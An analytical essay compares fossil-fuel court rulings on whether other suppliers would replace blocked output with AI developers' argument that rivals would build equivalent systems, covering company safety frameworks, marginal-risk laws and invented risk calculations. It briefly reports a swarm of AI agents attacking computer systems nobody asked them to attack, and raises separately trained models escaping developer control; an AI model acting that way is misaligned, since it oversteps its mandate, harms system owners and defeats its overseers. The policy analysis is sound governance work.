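The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Preston and the Dutch judges both lacked a good estimate of what others would supply, and in each case the party that needed one lost. If the Dutch case had been about Shell's own oil fields, the outcome could easily have depended on who bore the burden, because Shell would have struggled to prove that other producers would replace every barrel, and Milieudefensie might have struggled to prove how many barrels would not be replaced.

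The cases also differed in whether the ruling had benefits besides reducing emissions. Refusing the Rocky Hill mine protected Gloucester whatever happened to world emissions. When a court cancels an unlawful approval, the claimants also gain something, because the authority has to decide again on a proper basis. Milieudefensie sought the order against Shell only to reduce climate change, so if the order failed to do that, no other benefit would justify it.

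Courts can avoid this difficulty by ordering something other than a cut in emissions. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). A company can do that whether or not its rivals would sell the same fuel. In *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, Sarliève (2026) asks whether legislators will now act too. The question is fair because accounting for emissions does not by itself reduce them.

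The form of the order also helps explain why Shell succeeded where mining companies had failed. A refused permit stops a company from mining a particular deposit, even if it offers to give up something else. The 2021 order set a total for emissions and let Shell decide how to reach it. Courts often leave companies this freedom because judges don't want to run a business, but here it allowed Shell to argue that it could obey the order in full without leaving any oil in the ground.

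## Where do AI developers and AI rules make the same claim?

AI companies rarely need permission to build a new system, so they seldom have to defend one before a judge or planning authority. They make the replaceability claim mostly in essays and in their own safety policies. The claim is that a company's system adds little or no risk because others would build an equivalent one. Chief executives use it to explain why they build AI at all, and companies use it in their policies to set out when they may relax their precautions. Companies and lawmakers also use a related idea, marginal risk, to measure how dangerous a model is.

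### Reasons to build at all

The claim is older than most of today's leading AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Later that year they helped found OpenAI, which Altman now runs.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, made a similar claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back.

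The word "nearly" is a concession that coal companies usually don't make. Some coal stays in the ground when other mines replace only part of a blocked mine's output, but if an AI developer drops out, other companies may eventually build everything it would have built, though later. If the nearest rival is four months behind, the world gets the same system up to four months later.

The value of such a delay depends on how people use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their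 developers intend.

His point about authoritarian countries is closer to carbon leakage than to market substitution. The September essay says that not building AI either loses its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Waratah likewise said its coal would displace dirtier coal. Both arguments imply that restraint would do harm, and they need evidence about how bad the replacement would be as well as how likely it is.

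Amodei gives some evidence about how likely replacement is. In November he wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But these gaps are between companies that are competing with each other, so they don't show how fast the followers would advance if the leader stopped. Followers can copy a leader's methods and use its success to raise money.

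Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of this point, conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good safety practices push others to match them. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws its rivals into the race for more powerful AI as well as the race for safety. If a company can influence its rivals this much, it can't also assume they would act the same way without it.

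### Statements in favour of slowing down

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI progress, eight months after he had called substantial slowing untenable. He gave two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

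Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposed slowdown. They are two of the competitors who were supposed to carry on regardless. Their approval required nothing of them, though, so it doesn't show that they would slow down. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that the company proposing the slowdown is currently winning.

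On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

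The six-week delay is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that competition makes restraint impossible for a company. It is much weaker evidence about whether one company's restraint slows the whole field, because the stated purpose was to make Anthropic's own model safer, which the company could do whatever its rivals did. Amodei still says that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is both infeasible and undesirable.

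### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes a more limited claim about rivals. The policy covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI promises such safeguards during development too.

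But OpenAI may change these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first have to

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
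- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. But the clause sets a stricter standard than the Bureau of Land Management set for itself in the Wyoming case. OpenAI can invoke it only after somebody has released a dangerous system, not on a prediction that somebody will. The clause also requires confirmation of the change, which is roughly what the Tenth Circuit found missing, though OpenAI does the confirming itself.

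The condition about overall risk still requires something like a substitution rate. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards turn away 100 would-be attackers, and 80 of them could get the same help from the rival's model. If OpenAI removed the safeguards, it would help 20 would-be attackers whom nobody else would have helped. They might live where the rival's model isn't available, or need a skill that it lacks. OpenAI would have to estimate that number, or at least argue that it was small, before it could honestly say that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

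The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. Suppose three companies' filters block 95%, 90% and 50% of dangerous requests. The two more careful companies could both drop to 51% and still be more protective than the third. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards judges whether that condition is met. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight.

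Safeguards have since come to require more computing power, which gives OpenAI more reason to care what its rivals do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for customers or research. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, so it may change or remove the clause.

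Google DeepMind and Meta have also tied their precautions to what other developers do. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that some of its measures would protect society only if all the relevant developers took them, and that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, since it doesn't require a rival to release anything dangerous first. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its top risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, that level would no longer cover a model once another developer had released one that could do the same.

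### How Anthropic's exception became a general rule

The claim has become more important in Anthropic's safety policy. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised specific safeguards once a model reached set levels of capability. In a footnote, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed such a level, or was about to, without equivalent measures, on the grounds that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

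Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version no longer treats careless rivals as a special case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

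Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The 2024 footnote applied only if a particular rival had passed a threshold or was close to passing it. The current policy drops the general commitment in advance, based on a forecast about rivals.

Anthropic has replaced that commitment with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. These mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

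| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
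| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises treat poor evidence in the opposite way from Rocky Hill. Preston would not assume that other mines would replace the coal until the company proved it. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that dangerous rivals are absent. If it can't tell, which it expects to be common, it has not promised to delay. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and the November delay shows it can act without waiting for its rivals.

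The policy places conditions on using the claim as well. It calls the argument a "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as arguing that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors',
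- how that comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This promise resembles the rule in *Finch*, under which the public sees a project's gross emissions before anyone subtracts the emissions other suppliers would have produced.

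Using the word "unavoidably" assumes part of the answer. The risk from a model is hard to avoid once its weights are on thousands of private computers, because nobody can recall it. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and the risk from a model that doesn't exist yet is almost by definition avoidable.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the rewrite, called the shift from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive" and said the earlier policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. That is slightly too strong given the 2024 footnote, but an exception that needs a specific trigger is still very different from a general refusal to commit. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thinks in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a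 company won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If they do, Anthropic's forecast about careless rivals will have been partly self-fulfilling.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds over what is already available. Any sensible risk assessment has to consider it in some form. A chatbot that gives the boiling point of chlorine tells a poisoner nothing new, because chemistry textbooks already include it. The result depends on what the assessor counts as already available.

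Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 untrained groups trying to make a biological weapon would succeed with books and websites, 4 in 1,000 with AI models already on the market, and 5 in 1,000 with a new model. Rivals will probably release an equally capable model next year. The new model adds 4 successes per 1,000 groups compared with books and websites, 1 compared with existing AI models, and none compared with the rivals' expected model.

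| What the new model is compared with | Successes per 1,000 without it | Successes it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Books, websites and ordinary software | 1 | 4 |
| Those, plus AI models already released | 4 | 1 |
| Those, plus models that rivals may release next year | 5 | 0 |

Only the last row depends on a forecast about future rivals, so only that row contains the same kind of claim the coal companies made. The other rows compare the model with things that already exist, and researchers can test those comparisons by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the older tools. The last row also leaves out a year in which the new model would be the only one of its kind.

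Counting rivals' existing models can also hide growth in the total risk. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds one success per 1,000 to the previous model's rate, every company can truthfully report a marginal risk of one per 1,000, even though the total has risen from 1 to 11 per 1,000. In the earlier example of the ten mines, separate studies of each mine likewise made the combined effect look small.

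OpenAI leaves other companies' models out of the comparison when it decides whether a model is dangerous. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with "tools available in 2021", before most people had used a powerful chatbot. Because that date is fixed, the baseline does not rise as companies release stronger models. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. Under its clause on less careful rivals, OpenAI considers other companies' models only when deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

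### How the laws measure it

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information a model gives if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI systems that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a library book as the other source, but not a competitor's chatbot. This exclusion is the first row of the table above.

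The exclusion covers only information. It wouldn't help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack on its own, even if human hackers had done the same before. It may not cover prolonged coaching either. Amodei writes that Anthropic's main fear about biological weapons is interactive advice on obscure steps over weeks or months, rather than a single fact such as a virus's genome. A textbook doesn't offer that advice in a "substantially similar form". But the wording seems to leave a gap, because if somebody posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on an ordinary website, the next developer might argue that the information is now public.

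Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act excuses a large developer because a rival is less careful. The main duties in both laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold Amodei cites. A smaller company could therefore release a comparable model under lighter rules or none, which gives large developers some basis for saying that less regulated rivals would release similar models if they did not. But probably few developers below that threshold can train the most powerful models.

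SB 53 can also give legal force to a company's own clauses, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival behaves badly, doing so would comply with the framework. But OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company that relaxed its safeguards under its voluntary policy would therefore still have to check whether its legal framework allowed that.

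The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a different comparison. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have acceptable risks, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison, which will often rule out a competitor's closed model. A developer therefore gains nothing under this provision by saying that its model is no worse than a dangerous one. The code also commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

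### Who can refuse a release?

In every fossil fuel case about a permit, an official had the power to refuse it. Most AI laws give no official that power. In California, for example, a developer doesn't need approval to release a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of the rules on disclosure, reporting and following the published framework, but not for the release of a model that is too dangerous.

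New York came closer to putting this claim before a court. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have argued that its model's risk was reasonable because equivalent models were already on sale, and a court would have had to decide whether that mattered. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

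Companies don't need the European Commission's permission before they release a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company resisting such an order could argue that Europeans would switch to a competitor's equally risky model. The Commission would have a good reply, because it can apply the same restriction to every provider in the European market, whereas the Dutch court ruling on Shell's sales did not bind Shell's rivals.

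China comes closest to a permit system. Companies there generally must pass a security assessment and register before they offer chatbots and similar services to the public, so officials can keep a service off the market. But the assessment focuses heavily on a service's output, including politically forbidden content, and arguing that another company would break the same rules is a weak defence.

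Elsewhere, the developer usually decides. When Anthropic's board and trust consider a marginal risk analysis, their role is roughly that of a planning commission reviewing a mining company's market forecast, except that the applicant and the authority are the same organisation. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but these evaluators can only report what they find and can't block a release.

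Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would change this. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. If a regulator had to apply such limits, developers could tell the regulator that a rival would go ahead anyway. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that complying with the legislation should not protect companies from being sued when they fail to take reasonable care. A developer sued over an attack could then argue that the attacker would have used another company's model, and a judge would have to decide whether that was true and whether it was a defence.

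## What can an AI regulator take from these cases, and where does the comparison fail?

No court has yet had to decide whether an AI developer can excuse a dangerous system by arguing that rivals would build one anyway. A regulator who hears that claim can ask most of the questions judges asked about coal and oil, because those questions test whether a prediction about other suppliers has any support. The formula for the substitution rate is much less useful, since AI companies don't respond to a competitor's absence the way mining companies do.

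Hardly anyone has compared the fossil fuel and AI industries on this point. The closest attempt seems to be *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes requiring AI companies to hold allowances for their computing. It coins the term "AI leakage", by analogy with carbon leakage, for companies relocating to avoid the cost of allowances. But the paper is about energy efficiency, not catastrophes, so applying the fossil fuel rulings to dangerous AI systems is an inference. The judges were not thinking about AI, and their decisions do not bind AI regulators.

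### Questions for the developer

An AI developer who says that someone else will build the same system should name the companies it has in mind and estimate when each could release an equivalent system, what that would cost them, and what safeguards they would use. In the Wyoming coal case, the Bureau of Land Management referred to many other mines but had no figures for how much coal they could produce, how fast, or at what price.

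It should also name the tasks for which the rival's system would be equivalent. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which models the release of AI that both attackers and defenders could use, Commey (2026) points out that one model can replace another at finding software flaws but not at breaking into networks unaided. A general benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a rival's model could do the same damage.

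The regulator has to be just as specific about what it would be refusing, because the Shell case depended on the difference between pumping oil and reselling it. A cloud company that stops hosting another developer's model is much like Shell as a reseller, since customers can rent the same model elsewhere. A developer that never trains its model leaves a real gap in supply. Training the model but not selling it falls somewhere in between, because the developer can still use it in its own research and someone could still try to steal it.

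The regulator should then ask for evidence. Briscoe called the bureau's claim a "blanket assertion" with no hard data behind it. For AI, useful data would include tests of rivals' existing models on the dangerous task and a record of how long those rivals took to match the developer's earlier systems. In the Rocky Hill case, the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales expected the mining company to prove its claim, whereas the Dutch court expected the campaigners to disprove Shell's. An AI regulator should decide in advance which side has the burden of proof. The developer is the obvious choice, but it may know little about its rivals' unreleased work. A regulator that supervises several companies can ask the rivals directly.

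The developer's case for its own product may contradict its claim about rivals. The coal bureau argued that other mines would replace all the coal, while conceding that their coal lacked the "cost, environmental, or safety advantages" of the Wyoming mines. A company that tells investors its model is a year ahead of the competition can't easily tell a regulator that competitors would match it within three months. Calling its model the safest on the market creates a similar problem, because a less safe model is not an equivalent. (That can also help the developer, as dirtier replacement coal would have helped Waratah.)

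Next, the regulator should check whether the estimate leaves out an effect that could change the answer. The Liberty and Gulf of Mexico studies omitted foreign oil buyers, which made refusing to drill look useless or even harmful. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating its rivals' release dates as fixed, when its own release might bring them forward, or by ignoring the months before a rival catches up.

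Finally, the regulator should ask whether the harm would be acceptable if nobody else were building such a system. The question comes from Preston's view in Rocky Hill that an unacceptable harm stays unacceptable whoever causes it, but it can be useful even to a regulator who rejects that view. If the harm would be acceptable, the developer doesn't need to mention its rivals. Otherwise, the whole case for release depends on a forecast about other companies, and the regulator should check that forecast carefully.

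### An example with two developers

An invented example shows how much the answers matter. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that carries a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month for 24 months, after which better defences make it harmless. Adding the monthly risks gives a gross risk of about 2.4%. A rival has an 80% chance of releasing an equivalent model after 6 months.

If the regulator refuses the release, the rival's model may still be in use for the last 18 months, so the risk is 80% of 18 × 0.1%, or 1.44%. Suppose a second model would add no risk while the first is available, perhaps because a terrorist needs only one. The total risk if the developer releases its model is then 2.4%, so the release adds 0.96 percentage points, or 40% of the developer's gross risk. The result is the same if the rival would release its model only when the developer does not, which is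 the situation most like market substitution.

Now suppose the rival would release its model in either case, and each model could escape control separately. The risks then add up to 3.84% with both models, compared with 1.44% with only the rival's, so the developer adds the full 2.4 points. The forecast about the rival hasn't changed, but it no longer reduces the developer's contribution.

Reality may lie between these cases. If the rival's model adds only half of its own risk while the developer's is in use, the developer adds 0.96 + 0.72 = 1.68 points. A developer that wants credit for replacement therefore has to show both a high chance that a rival will release a model and either that the rival would have stayed out if the developer had released its own, or that two models are hardly more dangerous than one.

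The table returns to the case in which a second model adds no risk, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gross risk | Risk the developer adds | Share of gross risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.4% | 0.96 points | 40% |
| Rival is certain to release after 6 months | 2.4% | 0.6 points | 25% |
| Rival takes 12 months instead of 6 | 2.4% | 1.44 points | 60% |
| Models stay dangerous for 60 months instead of 24 | 6% | 1.68 points | 28% |

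In the last row, the developer's share falls even though the risk it adds rises. A developer that wanted to look replaceable could choose a long period and report only its percentage share, so a regulator should also ask for the added risk in percentage points.

The example also shows why Preston's approach to uncertainty was too blunt for this purpose. He weighed all of the mine's emissions because replacement was unproven. A regulator with good evidence that replacement is 80% likely can give it that weight.

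### How quickly are AI systems replaced?

Six months is a realistic delay for some rivals. *SoK* (2026), a November review of how well AI finds and fixes software flaws, measured how long other systems took to match the first system to reach a high level of ability. Publicly available systems took at most seven to nine months, depending on how accurate their work had to be. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took at most 10 to 14 months to catch up at finding and confirming flaws. On benchmarks, open-weight models are about eight months behind closed ones.

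Other estimates are similar or shorter. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, where the gap had previously been six to ten months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats an older estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI. Amodei's figures for the gaps between companies are roughly in this range.

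These averages can hide large differences between tasks. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. A developer could reasonably have said that its closed model added little on that test. But the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the test may have been too easy to reveal differences between them.

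Like Amodei's figures, these lags don't show how fast the followers would advance if the leader stopped.

A recent estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to address this more directly. After Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the group's model estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days. This could be read to mean that rivals would make up about 94% of the lost time, taking six weeks as 42 days.

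That would misread the estimate, because Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a new model, "while not stopping R&D", as Lifland puts it. During those weeks, its researchers could keep improving methods and using existing models. The company therefore recovers much of the lost time itself, much as a mine might close one pit for six weeks while its crews keep digging in the others. Lifland also thinks the figure is slightly too low.

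The group's estimates for another policy show the problem even more clearly. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They say the delay is this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

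A 60-day wait that causes a 126-day delay would imply a substitution rate of minus 110%, which makes no sense as a measure of what rivals replace. The delay can exceed 60 days because the wait applies to each new model in turn. All these estimates measure how much a policy slows progress, without isolating how much of the lost progress other companies would make up.

### What rivals do when one company holds back

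When a government blocks a coal mine, the price of coal rises and other mining companies have a reason to dig more. An AI company that holds back a model doesn't raise its rivals' reward in quite the same way. A rival may release only what it had already planned. In that case, if the models' risks add up, blocking the developer's model prevents all the risk it would have added, which weakens the developer's argument that rivals would replace it.

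When one AI company slows down, its rivals might even slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete to finish first but share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, when one company slows down, the others do too, but by less. In the terms of the coal cases, this is a negative substitution rate, because one company's restraint reduces its rivals' activity as well as its own. Gan warns that this result depends on how the companies expect to share the commercial prize, so rivals won't always respond this way.

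Even so, one company's restraint achieves much less in the model than a rule that binds all three. Gan looks at the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the companies compete. Under a common rule it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the size of the fall is only illustrative.

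In Gan's model, customers don't affect the companies' payoffs, which leaves out the part of the AI business that is most like the coal market. If a regulator keeps one chatbot off the market, many of its users will subscribe to another, and the rival can spend the money on chips. Investors and researchers may move too. This shift helps the developer's argument and could outweigh the slowdown that Gan predicts, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

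The claim that a rival would carry on can also be true without justifying the developer's decision to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose safety knowledge improves over time. In one possible outcome, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races too, but once it is a certain distance beyond what is safe, it still makes sense for it to pause until either safety knowledge or the rival catches up.

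At moderate levels of danger, an all-out race and a pause by the leader can both be stable outcomes. Each firm races if it expects the other to, so predicting that rivals won't stop helps make the prediction true. If the danger is high enough, only the pause remains stable. A coal company's forecast about other mines has much less influence on what those mines do.

### Substitutes that suit some users and not others

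A tonne of coal from one mine can usually replace a tonne from another. AI models vary more, and so do the people who want them. Commey separates three groups: skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunists, who attack only when it is easy; and defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. A skilled attacker may be able to steal a model or buy access through a middleman, but an opportunist probably can't.

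In Commey's main example, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a model the developer withholds, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. If almost no opportunists would, a public release gives 39% of skilled attackers, 50% of defenders and nearly all opportunists a capability they would otherwise lack by then. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how a single substitution rate could mislead. A developer might truthfully say that a hostile government would get a similar system anyway, even though thousands of less capable people would not.

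This mostly weakens the developer's argument, but it also gives developers a reason for release. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers a head start. Commey does not conclude that companies should always release such models. The extra opportunists, and the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded model, may matter more than that head start.

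AI models also differ from coal in that they can be copied. To replace 100 tonnes of coal, another mine has to dig 100 tonnes. Once a rival publishes an equivalent model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it, so replacement may become almost complete very quickly. After publication, this strongly supports the developer's claim that others would replace its model if it were blocked.

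Until a rival has published an equivalent model, a regulator should be cautious about letting a developer publish its own weights, because others can copy them. If the developer predicts that a rival will publish an equivalent within three months and the rival never does, the regulator can't undo the release. A court that wrongly approves a coal mine can sometimes stop it later, with much of the coal still in the ground, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. A regulator should therefore demand better evidence that a rival would supply an equivalent before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it sells access to the model.

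### Rivals that learn from the leader

One AI release can speed up others, because rivals can study a new model, copy its methods and train their own models on its answers. Coal mines don't depend on each other in this way, so closing one doesn't make it harder to dig coal at another.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this effect in a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of new things to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

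In the two-developer example, if the rival needs 12 months to produce an equivalent once the developer stops, the developer adds 1.44 points of risk instead of 0.96, as the table shows. A developer that uses today's six-month lag as its estimate would leave out its own effect on the rival, much as the ocean bureau left out foreign oil buyers.

The numbers are not strong evidence by themselves. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and then calculated how much copying by the follower would fit them, so the 81% cannot be used to support those assumptions. In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. The effect is therefore likely to be small for a well-funded American rival and larger for a company that relies on copying.

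### One catastrophe may be enough

Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so avoiding a tonne prevents about the same amount whatever other countries emit. Catastrophic risks don't always add up this way. If two developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 75%. Stopping one of them lowers that chance to 50%, a fall of only 25 points. When the overall danger is already high, stopping one developer therefore achieves less than its own risk suggests. This helps a developer argue that blocking it would achieve little, but it is an odd defence because it works only if the industry is extremely dangerous.

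When both chances are small, the combined risk is close to their sum, as in the 2.4% example. Adding another developer can also make the existing ones more dangerous. In Gan's model of competing companies, each company has a stronger reason to hurry as the number of competitors rises. That weakens the developer's argument, because its own presence then causes part of the risk from its rivals.

Gan's main calculation divides a fixed industry risk among the companies, so another company adds no risk unless one of them speeds up. When Gan gives each company a fixed risk of its own, the total rises as more join, even if each does less research. Theory alone can't settle which assumption is right, so a regulator should ask a developer which one its risk estimate uses and whether it fits the danger in question. Someone planning a biological attack may need only one model, so further models may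 add little risk, but each separately trained model might escape its developer's control.

### When a careful developer would leave a careless one ahead

AI developers have a stronger version of Waratah's argument about dirty coal. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends largely on how carefully companies develop it and how governments regulate it. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay gives an example in which quick development has an 80% chance of going well with a careful developer and a 60% chance with anyone else, so a careful developer that stops alone makes a good outcome less likely.

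Whether that follows depends on how the careful developer's presence affects the careless one. Suppose the rival in the example would release a model twice as dangerous, with a 0.2% monthly risk. If the regulator refuses the careful developer, the risk is 80% of 18 × 0.2%, or 2.88%. If the careful developer's presence would keep the rival out, approving the careful developer reduces the risk from 2.88% to 2.4%. By the same reasoning as for dirty coal, refusal then does more harm than good if the rival's model is more than about 1.67 times as dangerous as the careful developer's.

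But AI companies usually release competing models side by side. If this rival would release its model anyway and the risks are additive, the careful developer's model adds 2.4 points to the 2.88 instead of replacing the dangerous model. Adding careful companies to a market does not by itself reduce the risk from careless ones.

The careful developer can still reduce total risk by making its rivals safer, which is what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. With one rival in this example, its influence would have to remove five-sixths of the rival's risk to offset the risk from its own model. With five such rivals, it would need to remove about one-sixth from each. The argument is therefore stronger in an industry with many developers, if the rivals copy the careful developer's precautions.

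A regulator could ask for evidence that the developer influences its rivals, such as safeguards that they adopted soon after the developer did and would probably not have adopted otherwise. It could also ask whether the developer needs to be in the lead to have this influence. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence its rivals more strongly, but adds in a footnote that the effect "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. If so, a careful developer could accept a delay without losing all its influence.

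### Why a regulator should sometimes count replacement

If a regulator ignores rivals and judges every system by its gross risk, a rule could look successful while making the world more dangerous. This is the best argument for considering rivals despite all these differences.

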